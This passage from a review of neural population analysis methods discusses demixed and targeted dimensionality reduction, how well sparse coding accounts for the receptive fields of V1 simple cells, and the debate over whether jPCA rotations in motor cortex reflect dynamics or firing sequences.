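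Unequal numbers of trials can also make the effect of one label look like the effect of another. Suppose the neuron in the worked example has 100 trials in each of the conditions with rates 10 and 20, but only 10 trials in each of the others. Averaging over all trials gives 10.4 for stimulus 1 and 19.3 for stimulus 2. The apparent difference is 8.9 instead of 4, because most trials with stimulus 2 also had decision 2. Kobak and colleagues correct this by averaging within each condition first and then weighting all conditions equally. The correction works only if every combination of stimulus and decision occurs. Their rats almost never made mistakes with pure odours, so they had to leave the pure-odour trials out of the fit.

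*Multi-Integration of Labels across Categories for Component Identification (MILCCI)* (2026), which proposes an alternative, adds that dPCA does not handle trials of different lengths or sampling rates. Kobak and colleagues stretched the rats' self-paced trials to a common length and got similar components when they instead aligned short windows around each event.

Adding labels for every plausible variable only partly solves the problem, because the number of interaction terms grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Kobak and colleagues already needed about 100 neurons to separate time, stimulus and decision. A better remedy is to find trials on which the usual pairing of the confused variables does not hold. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* used error trials, on which the stimulus indicated one choice and the animal made the other. Both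 prefrontal and auditory cortex still carried information about the relevant stimulus beyond what the choice could explain.

Researchers can also test a method's labels on neurons whose true selectivity they know. *INTENSE* (2026) tested a method for finding which behaviours single neurons follow, using recorded sessions from 16 mice with the neural activity replaced by synthetic neurons. Keeping the real behaviour preserved the natural correlations between behavioural variables. The method never removed the true label from a synthetic place cell or replaced it with another, although some cells gained extra labels. A similar test would suit dPCA, but it would not reveal errors caused by unmeasured variables, such as a change in posture before each choice.

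### Targeted dimensionality reduction

An earlier method, targeted dimensionality reduction (TDR), uses regression to find one axis per variable. *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) used it to study two monkeys watching moving coloured dots. Depending on a cue, the monkeys had to judge either the direction of motion or the colour and ignore the other.

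Mante and colleagues first ran PCA on the average responses and kept 12 components to reduce noise. They then fitted each unit's firing rate as a weighted sum of choice, motion, colour and context. They used the motion weights across all units as the motion axis and built the other three axes the same way. Finally, they made the four axes perpendicular.

That last step can undo some of the demixing. In the two-neuron example, the stimulus pattern is (1, 0) and the decision pattern is (1, 1). If the analyst keeps the stimulus axis and adjusts the decision axis, the axes become (1, 0) and (0, 1). The decision axis then gives d alone, but the stimulus axis gives s + d. If the order is reversed, the stimulus axis gives s alone, but the decision axis gives a mixture. Kobak and colleagues found that the order mattered when the original axes were far from perpendicular, so they chose the best order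 for each dataset when comparing TDR with dPCA. dPCA still separated the variables better. TDR has the advantage that it can use continuous variables and does not need every combination, because it assumes that rates change linearly with each variable.

One axis per variable may also be too few. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found that prefrontal cortex used several dimensions for the context, the decision and the sensory information, and that the representations changed during the trial. A probabilistic version of TDR can estimate how many dimensions each variable needs, and *Model-based targeted dimensionality reduction for neuronal population data* (2018) reports that it found subspaces more accurately than dPCA. One of the paper's NIPS reviewers objected that the results relied heavily on simulated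 data. The objection is fair, since simulations can favour a method whose assumptions they share.

### Information present and information used

Mante and colleagues found that motion shifted population activity along the motion axis by a similar amount whether or not the monkey had to judge it. They concluded that the brain does not filter out irrelevant information before it reaches prefrontal cortex. The result for colour was unclear in one monkey because its colour and choice axes were too similar to separate. But an axis that carries information about a variable need not influence behaviour. In the two-neuron example, a downstream cell that gets input only from neuron 2 receives d but no information about the stimulus, even though the decoder (1, −1) recovers the stimulus perfectly.

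Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, tested this in artificial networks of 50 units trained on a similar task. A linear decoder found a strong signal for motion even when motion was irrelevant, but pushing a network's activity along the decoder's axis barely changed its choices. Langdon and Engel also fitted their own model, a small circuit of interacting variables, to both activity and choices. Pushing the network's activity by the same amount along an axis from this model changed its choices. They conclude that demixing may be the wrong objective for finding activity that drives behaviour.

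Their experiment is good evidence about decoders but does not test dPCA's encoders. In the two-neuron example, pushing activity along the decoder (1, −1) raises the stimulus signal by 2 but also lowers the decision signal by 1. Pushing along the encoder, (1, 0), would imitate the stimulus, so a fair test of a demixed component would stimulate the network along its encoder.

Activity that encodes no labelled variable may also matter. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* fitted models to recordings from mice that licked left or right after a delay, and reported that activity outside the dimensions for stimulus, choice and response drove the path towards a decision.

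Langdon and Engel also reanalysed the recordings from Mante and colleagues. Along the axes of their circuit model, the motion and colour signals were each weaker when irrelevant. When they removed the interactions between variables from the model, they got different axes with less suppression, which was closer to the original result. The same recordings contain both kinds of axis. On error trials the irrelevant signals were less suppressed, as expected if suppression helps the monkey choose correctly, but nobody tested this by stimulating the monkeys' neurons along either kind of axis.

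The circuit model is not the only one that fits. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, found two mechanisms that explained the prefrontal responses equally well. Context could change how prefrontal neurons interact, or it could slightly change the inputs they receive. Experimenters could look for the input change in the sensory areas that send those inputs.

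## Sparse coding and the match with visual cortex

PCA, ICA and dPCA are usually applied to recordings of brain activity, but the best-known work on sparse coding decomposed photographs and then compared the components with neurons. Olshausen and Field reported in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996) that these components resemble the receptive fields of cells in the primary visual cortex (V1). They proposed that V1 cells have these receptive fields because the fields produce a sparse code, in which only a few cells respond strongly to any one image. The resemblance is real, but several other theories also predict it.

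A cell's receptive field is the pattern of light and dark, at a particular place in view, that changes the cell's firing. Simple cells, a common type in V1, behave roughly like linear filters. Their receptive fields are typically localised (limited to a small area), oriented (most responsive to edges at a certain angle) and bandpass (most responsive to detail of a certain size). A typical field has a bright stripe beside a dark one. Earlier attempts to derive such fields from natural images, including those using PCA, had not produced a full set with all three properties.

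### Few active units from a large set

Olshausen and Field assumed that a few patterns from a large set are enough to build any small patch of a natural image. The set can be overcomplete, meaning it has more patterns than the patch has dimensions. They explored this case further in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997).

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the set contains three patterns, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). PCA or standard ICA could return at most two. The image (3, 3) can be written as 3 times the first pattern plus 3 times the second, as about 4.24 times the third, or as infinitely many other mixtures of the three. A sparse code for this image uses only the third pattern.

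To make this choice automatically, the method minimises

L = ‖x − As‖² + λ[p(s₁) + p(s₂) + …]

Here x is one image patch, A and s hold the patterns and their strengths as before, and the strengths stand for the activities of model neurons. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ. Olshausen and Field tried several penalties, including |s| and log(1 + s²), and got similar results. With |s|, the penalty for the two-pixel image is 6 using the first two patterns and 4.24 using the third. With log(1 + s²), the penalty is 3.3 for strengths of 5 and 0, and 5.2 for two strengths of 3.54, which have the same sum of squares.

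### Inference and learning

The algorithm alternates between two steps. During inference, it holds the patterns fixed and finds the best strengths for each patch. It moves each strength sᵢ in proportion to

bᵢ − Σⱼ Gᵢⱼsⱼ − (λ/2)p′(sᵢ)

The term bᵢ measures how well pattern i matches the patch. Gᵢⱼ is the overlap between patterns i and j, so active units suppress others with similar patterns. The last term pulls the strength towards zero. This competition and the penalty make a unit's final activity a nonlinear function of the image, even though the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the patterns.

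During learning, the algorithm holds the strengths fixed and changes each pattern aᵢ in proportion to

sᵢ(x − As)

averaged over many patches. The active patterns move towards whatever the reconstruction missed. Without a further constraint, the algorithm could lower the penalty just by lengthening the patterns and shrinking the strengths. Olshausen and Field prevented this by adjusting the length of each pattern to keep the variance of its strength constant.

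They first tested the algorithm on artificial images made from sparse combinations of known components, such as pixels, gratings or small striped patches. The algorithm started from random patterns and recovered the correct components in each case. This is good evidence that the method finds sparse structure when an image contains it.

### The patterns in photographs

Olshausen and Field then trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenery. They had filtered the photographs to reduce the dominance of gradual changes in brightness across the image. After about 400,000 patches, the vast majority of the patterns were localised, oriented and bandpass. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells. The kurtosis of the strengths,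 used here to measure sparseness, rose from 7 with the random starting patterns to 20 after training.

PCA's components, by contrast, spread across the whole patch and looked the same when the input was noise with the same frequency content as the photographs. They therefore gave no evidence of lines or edges. Sparse coding can detect these because it uses more than pairwise correlations.

Bell and Sejnowski (1996) applied their ICA network to natural scenes and also found filters that resembled the receptive fields of simple cells and the patterns found by Olshausen and Field. The filters' outputs were sparser than those of PCA. The agreement between the two studies is unsurprising, since common ICA algorithms favour sparse outputs.

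The pattern a unit contributes to rebuilding an image is not necessarily the unit's receptive field, just as an encoder in dPCA can differ from its decoder. To compare the units with neurons, Olshausen and Field therefore mapped each unit's receptive field much as a physiologist would, by showing the model single spots of light at every position and measuring the unit's response. The receptive fields were very similar to the patterns.

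### Shapes that the early models missed

Ringach (2002) made a stricter comparison in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*. He measured receptive fields in anaesthetised macaques by showing rapid sequences of gratings and identifying which ones preceded the spikes. He discarded 37 of 107 measurements because of possible eye movements or unstable results, leaving 70 cells.

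To each receptive field he fitted a Gabor function, which is a wave under a bell-shaped envelope:

exp(−x²/2σ₁² − y²/2σ₂²) cos(2πfx + φ)

The envelope has width σ₁ across the stripes and σ₂ along them, f is the frequency of the stripes, and φ sets their position. The number of stripes in the field depends on σ₁f. When σ₁f is 0.5, the central four standard deviations of the envelope cover two cycles, enough for several alternating stripes. When it is 0.1, they cover less than half a cycle, so the field looks like a blob.

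Ringach put published ICA filters and sparse-coding receptive fields through the same analysis. Both sets had more stripes than the receptive fields of real cells, and neither included many of the blob-like fields that are common in macaque V1. Sparse coding did reproduce one detail it wasn't designed to match. Its fields, like those of the more sharply tuned cells, tended to have a bright side and a dark side instead of being symmetric.

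Ringach thought it premature to reject either theory. The predicted shapes also depend on the photographs used, the filtering applied to them and the algorithm that finds the patterns, and few people had explored these choices. He published his measurements as a benchmark for future models.

Rehn and Sommer (2007), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, addressed the challenge by changing the penalty. The original penalties discourage high activity but allow many units to be slightly active. Rehn and Sommer used a fixed penalty, θ, for every active unit, whatever its strength. With their scaling of the error, a unit of strength s can lower the error by at most s²/2, so activating it can reduce the sum of error and penalty only if |s| exceeds √(2θ). At their chosen θ of 0.31, this threshold is about 0.79, so the network has no weakly active units.

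They trained this network and a version of the original one on the same kind of patches, giving each network three times as many units as a patch had pixels. They compared the units with 146 macaque cells. The new network produced blobs, edge detectors and fields with many stripes, in proportions close to those in the monkeys, while the original produced mainly edge detectors. The new network also needed far fewer simulated spikes to identify an image.

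However, Rehn and Sommer chose θ by testing values across several orders of magnitude and keeping the one whose receptive fields best matched the monkeys'. The match is therefore partly the result of fitting, although their paper's title calls it a prediction. But they tuned the original network the same way and it still failed to match, and spot checks suggested that small changes in θ made little difference. The comparison is good evidence that a fixed penalty per active unit fits the shapes better than the softer penalty does. It is weaker evidence that V1 minimises the number of active cells, because other changes to a model can also affect the shapes.

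### Many learning rules, similar filters

*Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity* (Saxe, Bhand and colleagues, 2011) compared five algorithms: sparse coding, ICA, a sparse autoencoder, a restricted Boltzmann machine (a probabilistic neural network) and K-means. K-means is a simple clustering method that assigns each patch to the nearest of a set of prototypes, then moves each prototype to the average of its patches. The researchers trained about 60,000 models with different settings and, for each algorithm, kept the one that best matched the biological data.

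All five algorithms learned localised, bandpass receptive fields. These matched macaque V1 reasonably well in bandwidth, length and aspect ratio, but not in preferred stripe frequency, and none reproduced the blobs. No algorithm was clearly best. With so many models, some good matches could have arisen by chance, so the researchers also chose settings using one sense (vision, hearing or touch) and tested them on the other two. These fits were slightly worse but showed the same strengths and weaknesses.

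Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, explained much of this agreement. In Hebbian learning, a connection grows when the cells on both sides of it are active together. They considered rules of the form

Δw ∝ x f(wᵀx)

where w is the list of connection weights onto a neuron, x is the image patch and f is some nonlinear function. Sparse coding with a single unit follows such a rule. If the strength cannot be negative, the penalty is |s| and the pattern has length 1, inference gives

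s = max(0, wᵀx − λ/2)

and learning changes w in proportion to xs, apart from a term that only rescales it. The function f is then a threshold. Some ICA algorithms follow the same rule with a different f. With f(u) = u³, for instance, learning increases the average of u⁴, which amounts to maximising kurtosis when the variance is fixed.

Brito and Gerstner trained single neurons on whitened photographs with ten choices of the function f, and seven produced localised, oriented receptive fields. A linear function failed because it can only detect differences in variance, which whitening removes. Two symmetric functions produced localised fields without an orientation. Reversing the sign of the seven successful functions produced random-looking patterns. Orientation selectivity required neither a large set of units nor competition between them, though competition made the fields more varied.

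The common cause is in the photographs. Most patches of a photograph have no edge at a given position and angle, but some have a strong one, so the output of an edge filter is usually small and occasionally very large. Any method that selects filters for such long-tailed outputs will tend to find edge filters. As with PCA's phantom waves, a simple property of the data largely determines the result, although the edges, unlike many of those waves, are really present in the data.

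Oriented filters are evidence against PCA as a model of simple cells, because PCA does not produce realistic ones. They are weak evidence about whether V1 uses sparse coding, ICA or something closer to K-means, because all of these would produce them. Physiologists had also described oriented receptive fields decades before these models existed, so modellers knew what result they needed. Olshausen and Field wrote that several algorithms based on similar principles seemed able to reach the same result, and listed direction selectivity and the responses of more complex cells as remaining challenges.

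Learning models can also predict what happens in animals raised in unusual surroundings. In one experiment, kittens wore goggles that let them see mainly one orientation, and many of their V1 cells came to prefer it. Saxe and colleagues simulated the goggles by filtering their photographs, and all five algorithms developed the same bias. The result is valuable evidence that cells adapt to what an animal sees, and it goes beyond matching the normal adult brain, but it supports all five algorithms equally.

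The range of shapes doesn't easily distinguish the theories either. Brito and Gerstner found that changing the number of neurons or the filtering of the photographs could affect the shapes more than changing the learning rule. Rehn and Sommer kept both the same in their main comparison, so the difference they found probably came from their penalty. But their networks had only three times as many units as pixels, whereas they cite an estimate that V1 has about 500 times as many neurons as input fibres. The shapes might change in a network of realistic size.

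### The small saving from oriented filters

Olshausen and Field argued that a good code makes its units as statistically independent as possible, which reduces redundancy. In *Natural Image Coding in V1*, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) tested whether this benefit could explain the oriented filters by measuring how much redundancy they remove. Each sample contained about 40,000 patches of 7 by 7 pixels. They compared ICA filters with a baseline that whitened the patches and then applied a random rotation, which gave filters with no obvious structure.

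For grey images, the baseline removed 3.13 bits of redundancy per dimension, and ICA removed only another 0.08 bits. ICA's oriented filters therefore accounted for 2.4 per cent of the total reduction for grey images and 3.2 per cent for colour images. Using larger patches made little difference to these figures. PCA needed fewer bits than ICA to rebuild an image with a given accuracy.

They also fitted a model in which the probability of a whitened patch depends only on its distance from the origin. Like the round cloud of two Gaussian sources, this model looks the same after any rotation, so it has no preferred filters. It has two parameters, while the ICA model for colour patches has more than 10,000, but it still described new images better than ICA. Its average code length for grey images was 1.65 bits per dimension, compared with 1.85 for ICA and 1.94 for the random baseline.

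The simpler model does well because image patches vary in contrast. A high-contrast patch tends to produce large outputs from many filters, so the outputs are not independent. Eichhorn and colleagues confirmed this by shuffling each ICA output separately across patches, which preserves its distribution but destroys its relationship with the others. When they converted the shuffled outputs back into outputs of the random filters, the distribution was almost Gaussian, unlike the one from real images.

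Sinz and Bethge (2008) found that contrast gain control, which adjusts responses nonlinearly according to image contrast, can remove much more redundancy than orientation selectivity can. V1 cells are known to make this adjustment. If V1's main function were to reduce redundancy, contrast gain control would therefore be a better example of it than orientation selectivity.

These results seriously weaken the claim that simple cells are oriented because this makes their outputs independent. They are less of a problem for sparse coding as a whole, because Eichhorn and colleagues tested linear filters with no more outputs than inputs. A sparse code can have many more units than inputs, and its units compete. V1 also has far more cells than inputs, so it is unlikely to be compressing them. A sparse code could still save energy or make images easier for later areas to interpret, and the redundancy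 measurements do not test either benefit.

### Sparseness in recorded neurons

If V1 uses a sparse code, its neurons should respond sparsely to natural scenes. *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision* (Vinje and Gallant, 2000) tested this in 61 neurons from two awake macaques. Vinje and Gallant showed the monkeys a film made by moving a window across a photograph along a simulated path of eye movements. The window was one to four times as wide as the classical receptive field, the area where a stimulus on its own can make the cell fire. Stimuli outside this area can still strengthen or weaken the cell's response.

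They measured each neuron's sparseness over the n frames of a film as

S = (1 − (mean of r)² / mean of r²) / (1 − 1/n)

where r is the response to a frame. S is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every frame and 1 if it responds to only one. Responses of 3, 1, 0 and 0 give 0.8.

| Width of film, in classical receptive fields | Average S | Average S after averaging within each fixation | Kurtosis of responses pooled across cells |
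|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 23% | 4.1 |
| 2 | 52% | 34% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 61% | 42% | 8.7 |
| 4 | 62% | 45% | 10.2 |

Sparseness rose as the film covered more of the surroundings, even after the researchers averaged out the brief bursts that followed each simulated eye movement. The responses of different neurons also became less alike. This fits sparse coding well, because units in the model suppress one another when they could represent the same part of an image. This prediction is about interactions between cells, so researchers cannot test it by examining the shapes of the cells' filters.

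General suppression followed by a threshold could also make responses sparser, even if it has nothing to do with coding images efficiently. Suppose a neuron's responses to four frames are 3, 1, 1 and 1, which gives an S of 0.33. If activity in the surroundings lowers every response by 1, the responses become 2, 0, 0 and 0, and S rises to 1. In another test, on 22 neurons, Vinje and Gallant found no significant difference in sparseness between responses to natural films and to random sequences of gratings. The recordings therefore show that the surroundings make responses sparser, but they provide little support for the claim that V1's code is specially matched to natural scenes.

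It is also hard to tell whether 62 per cent is high without a comparison. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, compared sparseness in ferrets of different ages and in awake and anaesthetised rats. Responses to natural films became less sparse as the ferrets gained visual experience. If V1 learned a sparse code from experience, they should have become sparser, just as training increased the kurtosis in Olshausen and Field's model. Responses were also sparser in anaesthetised rats than in awake ones.

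These findings count against the idea that V1 simply maximises sparseness. A defender can reply that sparse coding also aims to reduce reconstruction error. Neurons in a young or anaesthetised animal may respond rarely because they convey little about the image, and development could improve the reconstruction while making responses somewhat less sparse. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because experimenters would have to measure how much information the population carries as well as how sparsely it fires.

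Rehn and Sommer describe a test that could distinguish two versions of sparse coding by how units combine input from the eyes with suppression from neighbouring units. The two inputs add linearly in the original network but multiply in Rehn and Sommer's. The models' predictions therefore differ, though Rehn and Sommer expect that both models would need to be more biologically realistic before experimenters could compare them with recordings.

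## Rotations in motor cortex

When a monkey reaches for a target, the activity of its motor cortex seems to rotate. If the combined activity of the neurons is plotted on two suitably chosen axes, its path curves the same way for reaches in every direction. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012) reported this pattern in *Neural population dynamics during reaching* and interpreted it as evidence about how motor cortex produces movement. Critics replied that neurons firing one after another would produce the same pattern. The dispute is over whether the rotation is in the data, whether it is more than a firing sequence, and whether motor cortex generates it.

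Most earlier theories held that motor cortex represents movement, so that a neuron's firing rate at each moment is a function of quantities such as the hand's velocity or the target's position. Churchland and colleagues favoured a different description:

dr/dt = f(r) + u

Here r is the list of all the neurons' firing rates, f is an unknown function and u is input from outside. If u is small or simple, the activity at one moment largely determines the activity at the next. Preparing a reach then means setting the right starting state, and the later activity follows from it, much as a pendulum's swing follows from its release point.

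### How jPCA finds a rotation

Churchland and colleagues designed a method, jPCA, to look for such dynamics. It starts from firing rates averaged over trials, which the analyst rescales so that a few very active neurons do not dominate. At each moment, the analyst subtracts each neuron's average over all conditions, which leaves only the activity that differs between reaches. PCA then reduces the population to six components, so each moment of each condition becomes a point x with six coordinates. The final step is to fit

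dx/dt = Mx

The same matrix M has to predict the change in x at every moment and in every condition. jPCA also requires M to be skew-symmetric, meaning that M = −Mᵀ. The diagonal entries are then zero, and each entry above the diagonal is the negative of its mirror image below, so M has 15 free parameters instead of 36. Because xᵀMx = 0, the predicted velocity is always at right angles to x, so M can describe rotation but not growth or decay in the distance from the origin. M divides the six dimensions into three perpendicular planes, each with its own speed of rotation, and the analyst plots the plane with the fastest rotation.

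Two neurons are enough to illustrate the fit. Suppose one fires as cos(ωt) and the other as sin(ωt), relative to their means. Writing x₁ and x₂ for their rates,

dx₁/dt = −ωx₂

dx₂/dt = ωx₁

This skew-symmetric system fits exactly. Plotting one neuron against the other gives a circle, because the second neuron lags the first by a quarter of a cycle. If both neurons followed the cosine, the point would only move back and forth along a line.

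jPCA returns planes for any data, so analysts also need to know how well the rotation fits. They commonly report R², the share of the variation in dx/dt that M reproduces, and compare it with the R² of a matrix without the skew-symmetric constraint. If the two are close, most of the dynamics that a linear equation can capture are rotations.

### The evidence from reaching monkeys

Churchland and colleagues recorded 469 neurons one at a time from the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys, and another 364 single neurons or small groups with implanted arrays. The recordings formed nine data sets with 27 to 108 kinds of reach, some straight and others curved around obstacles. The researchers applied jPCA to 200 milliseconds of activity, starting just before the rapid change that precedes movement.

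In every data set, the population rotated in the same direction for all the reaches. The plane of fastest rotation captured 28 per cent of the variance on average, almost as much as the second and third principal components together. The rotation was therefore a prominent pattern in the data, not a minor one that the method had managed to extract. The skew-symmetric matrix fitted the data nearly as well as an unconstrained one.

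In two monkeys, the activity rotated at fitted speeds of 8.8 to 13.5 radians per second, or about 100 to 155 degrees in the 200 milliseconds analysed. Over a longer stretch, it completed only 1 to 1.5 cycles. The same analysis found rotations in the neural activity of a swimming leech and a walking monkey, but swimming and walking are rhythmic, while reaching is not.

To see whether familiar theories would predict these rotations, the researchers simulated neurons tuned to the hand's velocity and speed, and others tuned to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. Neither simulated population rotated consistently, and neither did recordings from the monkeys' muscles. In the two monkeys that made both fast and slow reaches, the rotation was larger but about 10 per cent slower during fast reaches, whereas most theories would predict that activity changes faster during faster reaches.

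Churchland and colleagues suggested that the brain could build muscle commands by adding such rotations together. They reproduced the activity of a shoulder muscle from two rotations of fixed frequency, with a correlation of at least 0.97 in each data set. This shows that the idea is workable, but the test was lenient because the model had five adjustable numbers for every reach. They concluded that motor cortex can be understood "as an engine of movement that uses lawful dynamics". They left open whether the relevant circuit lies within motor cortex or also includes the spinal cord and deeper parts of the brain.

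### Circles from a sequence of pulses

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) reanalysed one of these data sets, with 218 neurons and 108 conditions, in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*. They averaged each neuron's activity over all conditions and sorted the neurons by when this average peaked. The order was roughly the same in individual conditions. They then divided the neurons into early, intermediate and late groups and plotted each group's average activity on its own axis. This produced a family of curved paths without jPCA.

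Next, they shuffled the conditions separately for each neuron, so one neuron's response to a leftward reach could be paired with another's response to a rightward one. The curved paths hardly changed, so the neurons fired in the same order across reaches, and that order did not depend on how their activity varied together from one reach to another.

Lebedev and colleagues also simulated 218 neurons that had nothing to do with movement. Each neuron fired one bell-shaped pulse 1 millisecond after the previous neuron, and the pulse's height was random for every neuron and condition. jPCA returned noise from these data, but it returned circles when the researchers started the whole sequence 150 milliseconds later in half of the conditions. It also returned circles without the delay if they didn't subtract the average over conditions. When all the neurons fired at once, no version of the analysis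 gave circles.

Standard jPCA also found only noise in the shuffled recordings, but it found circles when the researchers delayed half the conditions by 100 milliseconds or skipped the subtraction. Lebedev and colleagues describe the failures to find circles as a technical fault that occurs because the calculation is ill-conditioned when conditions are very similar. They regard jPCA as little more than a way to illustrate lags between neurons.

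### What subtracting the average removes

The sine and cosine neurons suggest a different reading of these failures. What jPCA finds after the subtraction depends on how the conditions differ:

| Difference between conditions | What the subtraction leaves | Direction of rotation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | None |
| Both neurons become stronger or weaker together | Circles of different sizes, some starting on the opposite side of the centre | Same in every condition |
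| Each neuron's strength changes independently | Ellipses | Clockwise in some conditions, anticlockwise in others |
| Both neurons start earlier or later together | Circles that start at different points | Same in every condition |

If the two neurons' strengths change independently across conditions, the remainder doesn't always rotate in the same direction. It turns anticlockwise when both neurons are stronger than average, but clockwise when the cosine neuron is stronger than average and the sine neuron is weaker, so no single matrix M can fit both conditions.

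The random pulse heights in the simulation are independent changes of this kind, and shuffling the conditions creates them in real data. The added delays are changes that all the neurons share. The noise that jPCA returned was not just a numerical fault, because with the average removed, the method can find a consistent rotation only if neurons vary together from one condition to the next. The original recordings had a rotation without any artificial delay, and shuffling destroyed it. The rotation is therefore in the data, and a firing order common to every reach is not enough to explain it.

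But the subtraction leaves a rotation if the neurons fire in a fixed order and the whole sequence is merely stronger for some reaches than for others. This would also explain why the size of the rotation changed much more than its speed between fast and slow reaches. If only the strength varied, all the starting points would lie on one line through the centre of the plot, so any spread away from that line is evidence that the reaches also differ in other ways.

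Churchland and colleagues subtracted the average as a precaution. Without this step, they explained, the rotations often look alike in all conditions, and it is hard to tell dynamics from more trivial causes. Lebedev and colleagues objected that the equation should describe the neurons' actual firing rates, and that nobody had said which brain structure produces the average. For a linear system, the subtraction has a better justification than this objection allows. If every condition receives the same input u(t), then

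dx/dt = Mx + u(t)

and subtracting the average over conditions, x̄, gives

d(x − x̄)/dt = M(x − x̄)

Subtracting the average across reaches cancels the shared input and leaves the dynamics matrix M unchanged. The cancellation is exact only if the dynamics are linear and the input is the same for every reach, which researchers cannot take for granted in motor cortex. *Methylphenidate modulates motor cortical dynamics and behavior*, a more recent study of single trials, projected the activity into a condition-dependent subspace instead of subtracting the average.

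As a further warning, Lebedev and colleagues used ordinary regression to produce a circle and a figure of eight from the same recordings. A regression fitted to half of the conditions also produced both shapes from the other half. This shows that a weighted sum of 218 neurons can follow almost any smooth curve. The argument is weaker against jPCA, which has only six components, whereas a regression can also build its curve from patterns that hold very little of the variance.

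### Comparisons with simpler data

Michaels, Dann and Scherberger had raised a similar concern in 2016 but reached the opposite conclusion from Lebedev and colleagues. They simulated neurons that were tuned to the direction of movement and responded in sequence. According to Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, jPCA found rotations in this simulated population, and the shuffles from the 2012 study did not show that they were trivial. So tuning can produce rotations if the neurons respond at different lags. Michaels and colleagues then devised a stricter shuffle that preserved the covariances between neurons, and concluded that a dynamical system explained the recordings better than tuning did.

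Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) developed their surrogate data as a more general control, to test whether the rotations found by jPCA, a method Cunningham had helped design, were a by-product of simpler features of the data. The surrogates preserve three covariance matrices, one each for times, neurons and conditions. One version, tensor maximum entropy, finds the eigenvectors of each matrix, which are patterns over time, across neurons or across conditions. It then combines one pattern of each kind in every possible way and gives each combination an independent random strength from a normal distribution. It sets the variances of these strengths so that the surrogates reproduce all three matrices on average. Of all the distributions that do so, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds as little other structure as possible.

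The rotations in motor cortex were stronger than those in the surrogates. Kuzmina and colleagues, who criticize how others interpret rotations, accept that this comparison confirmed that the dynamical structure was not a by-product of simpler features. The comparison is good evidence that smooth firing, correlated neurons and similar conditions are not enough to explain how strong the rotations were. It also answers the objection that the rotations are only the phantom waves that PCA finds in smooth data.

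However, the surrogates do not preserve the firing order. They keep the similarities between neurons and between moments, but the random strengths scramble which neurons fire when. A real sequence that was stronger for some reaches than others would therefore probably exceed the surrogates too.

The analysis in *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles*, which found that motor cortex recordings were simpler across conditions than across neurons, has a similar limit. Its reasoning starts from two idealised models. If activity reflects ten external variables, every neuron's response is a mixture of ten basic responses, however many conditions there are. If activity instead follows x(t + 1) = Ax(t), then

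x(t) = Aᵗx(0)

and every condition is a mixture of a few basic trajectories, one for each dimension of the starting states.

The study applied the same test to models of motor cortex. Two models based on tuning to hand movement were simpler across neurons, whereas the recordings were simpler across conditions. Three models with strong internal dynamics were also simpler across conditions, although none had been fitted to neural data. Changing the frequency content of the recordings did not reverse their result, so the mismatch is a real problem for the tuning models.

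A firing sequence could more easily explain why the data are simpler across conditions than across neurons, without any need for the neurons to drive one another. If every reach evokes the same sequence at a different strength, one basic trajectory, scaled up or down, reproduces every condition. But reproducing every neuron's activity takes many basic responses, because each neuron peaks at its own time.

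### Sequences and rotations as one pattern

Whether to call the activity a sequence or a rotation is partly a choice of words. As with the grid cells, any shifted sine wave is a mixture of one sine and one cosine, so neurons that follow the same rhythm with different lags make the whole population rotate in a plane. Conversely, if a circuit really has two rotating variables and its neurons follow different mixtures of them, sorting the neurons by when their activity peaks will reveal a sequence. Finding either pattern therefore does not settle whether the dynamical account is correct.

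Kuzmina and colleagues developed this equivalence by showing mathematically that a travelling wave of activity, in which neurons fire equal pulses in turn at regular intervals, is sufficient but not necessary to make the population's activity rotate in a single condition. "Travelling" refers to the order of firing, and the calculation does not use the neurons' positions in the cortex. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* likewise describes rotations in networks trained to make decisions as essentially a by-product of sequential activity.

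To compare recordings without first reducing them to six components, Kuzmina and colleagues defined a measure called the gyration number. It starts from the matrix ẊXᵀ, which pairs each neuron's rate of change with every neuron's activity. For the sine and cosine neurons over a full cycle, this matrix is proportional to

| | Cosine neuron | Sine neuron |
|---|---|---|
| **Change in cosine neuron** | 0 | −1 |
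| **Change in sine neuron** | 1 | 0 |

The matrix's eigenvalues are purely imaginary, which indicates rotation, whereas real eigenvalues would indicate growth or decay. The gyration number consists of the real and imaginary parts of the largest pair of eigenvalues, each divided by the total size of all the eigenvalues. The two neurons score 1 for rotation and 0 for growth or decay.

The researchers calculated the measure for 59 recordings from five sources. Recordings from motor and premotor cortex during reaching had some of the highest rotation scores. Shuffled versions of the recordings from Churchland and colleagues scored much lower, and so did a data set from prefrontal cortex. This measure does not fit a rotation to the data, so its agreement with jPCA is further evidence that jPCA's fitting step did not create the rotations.

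Kuzmina and colleagues also report a travelling wave in every data set, but the evidence for it is less convincing. Sorting neurons by their peak times produces a diagonal band even if the peaks are random. A better check is to sort the neurons using half of the trials and look for the same order in the other half. The researchers also fitted their pulses separately to each neuron in each condition, so a close fit shows that individual traces have a hump but doesn't show that the humps belong to one wave.

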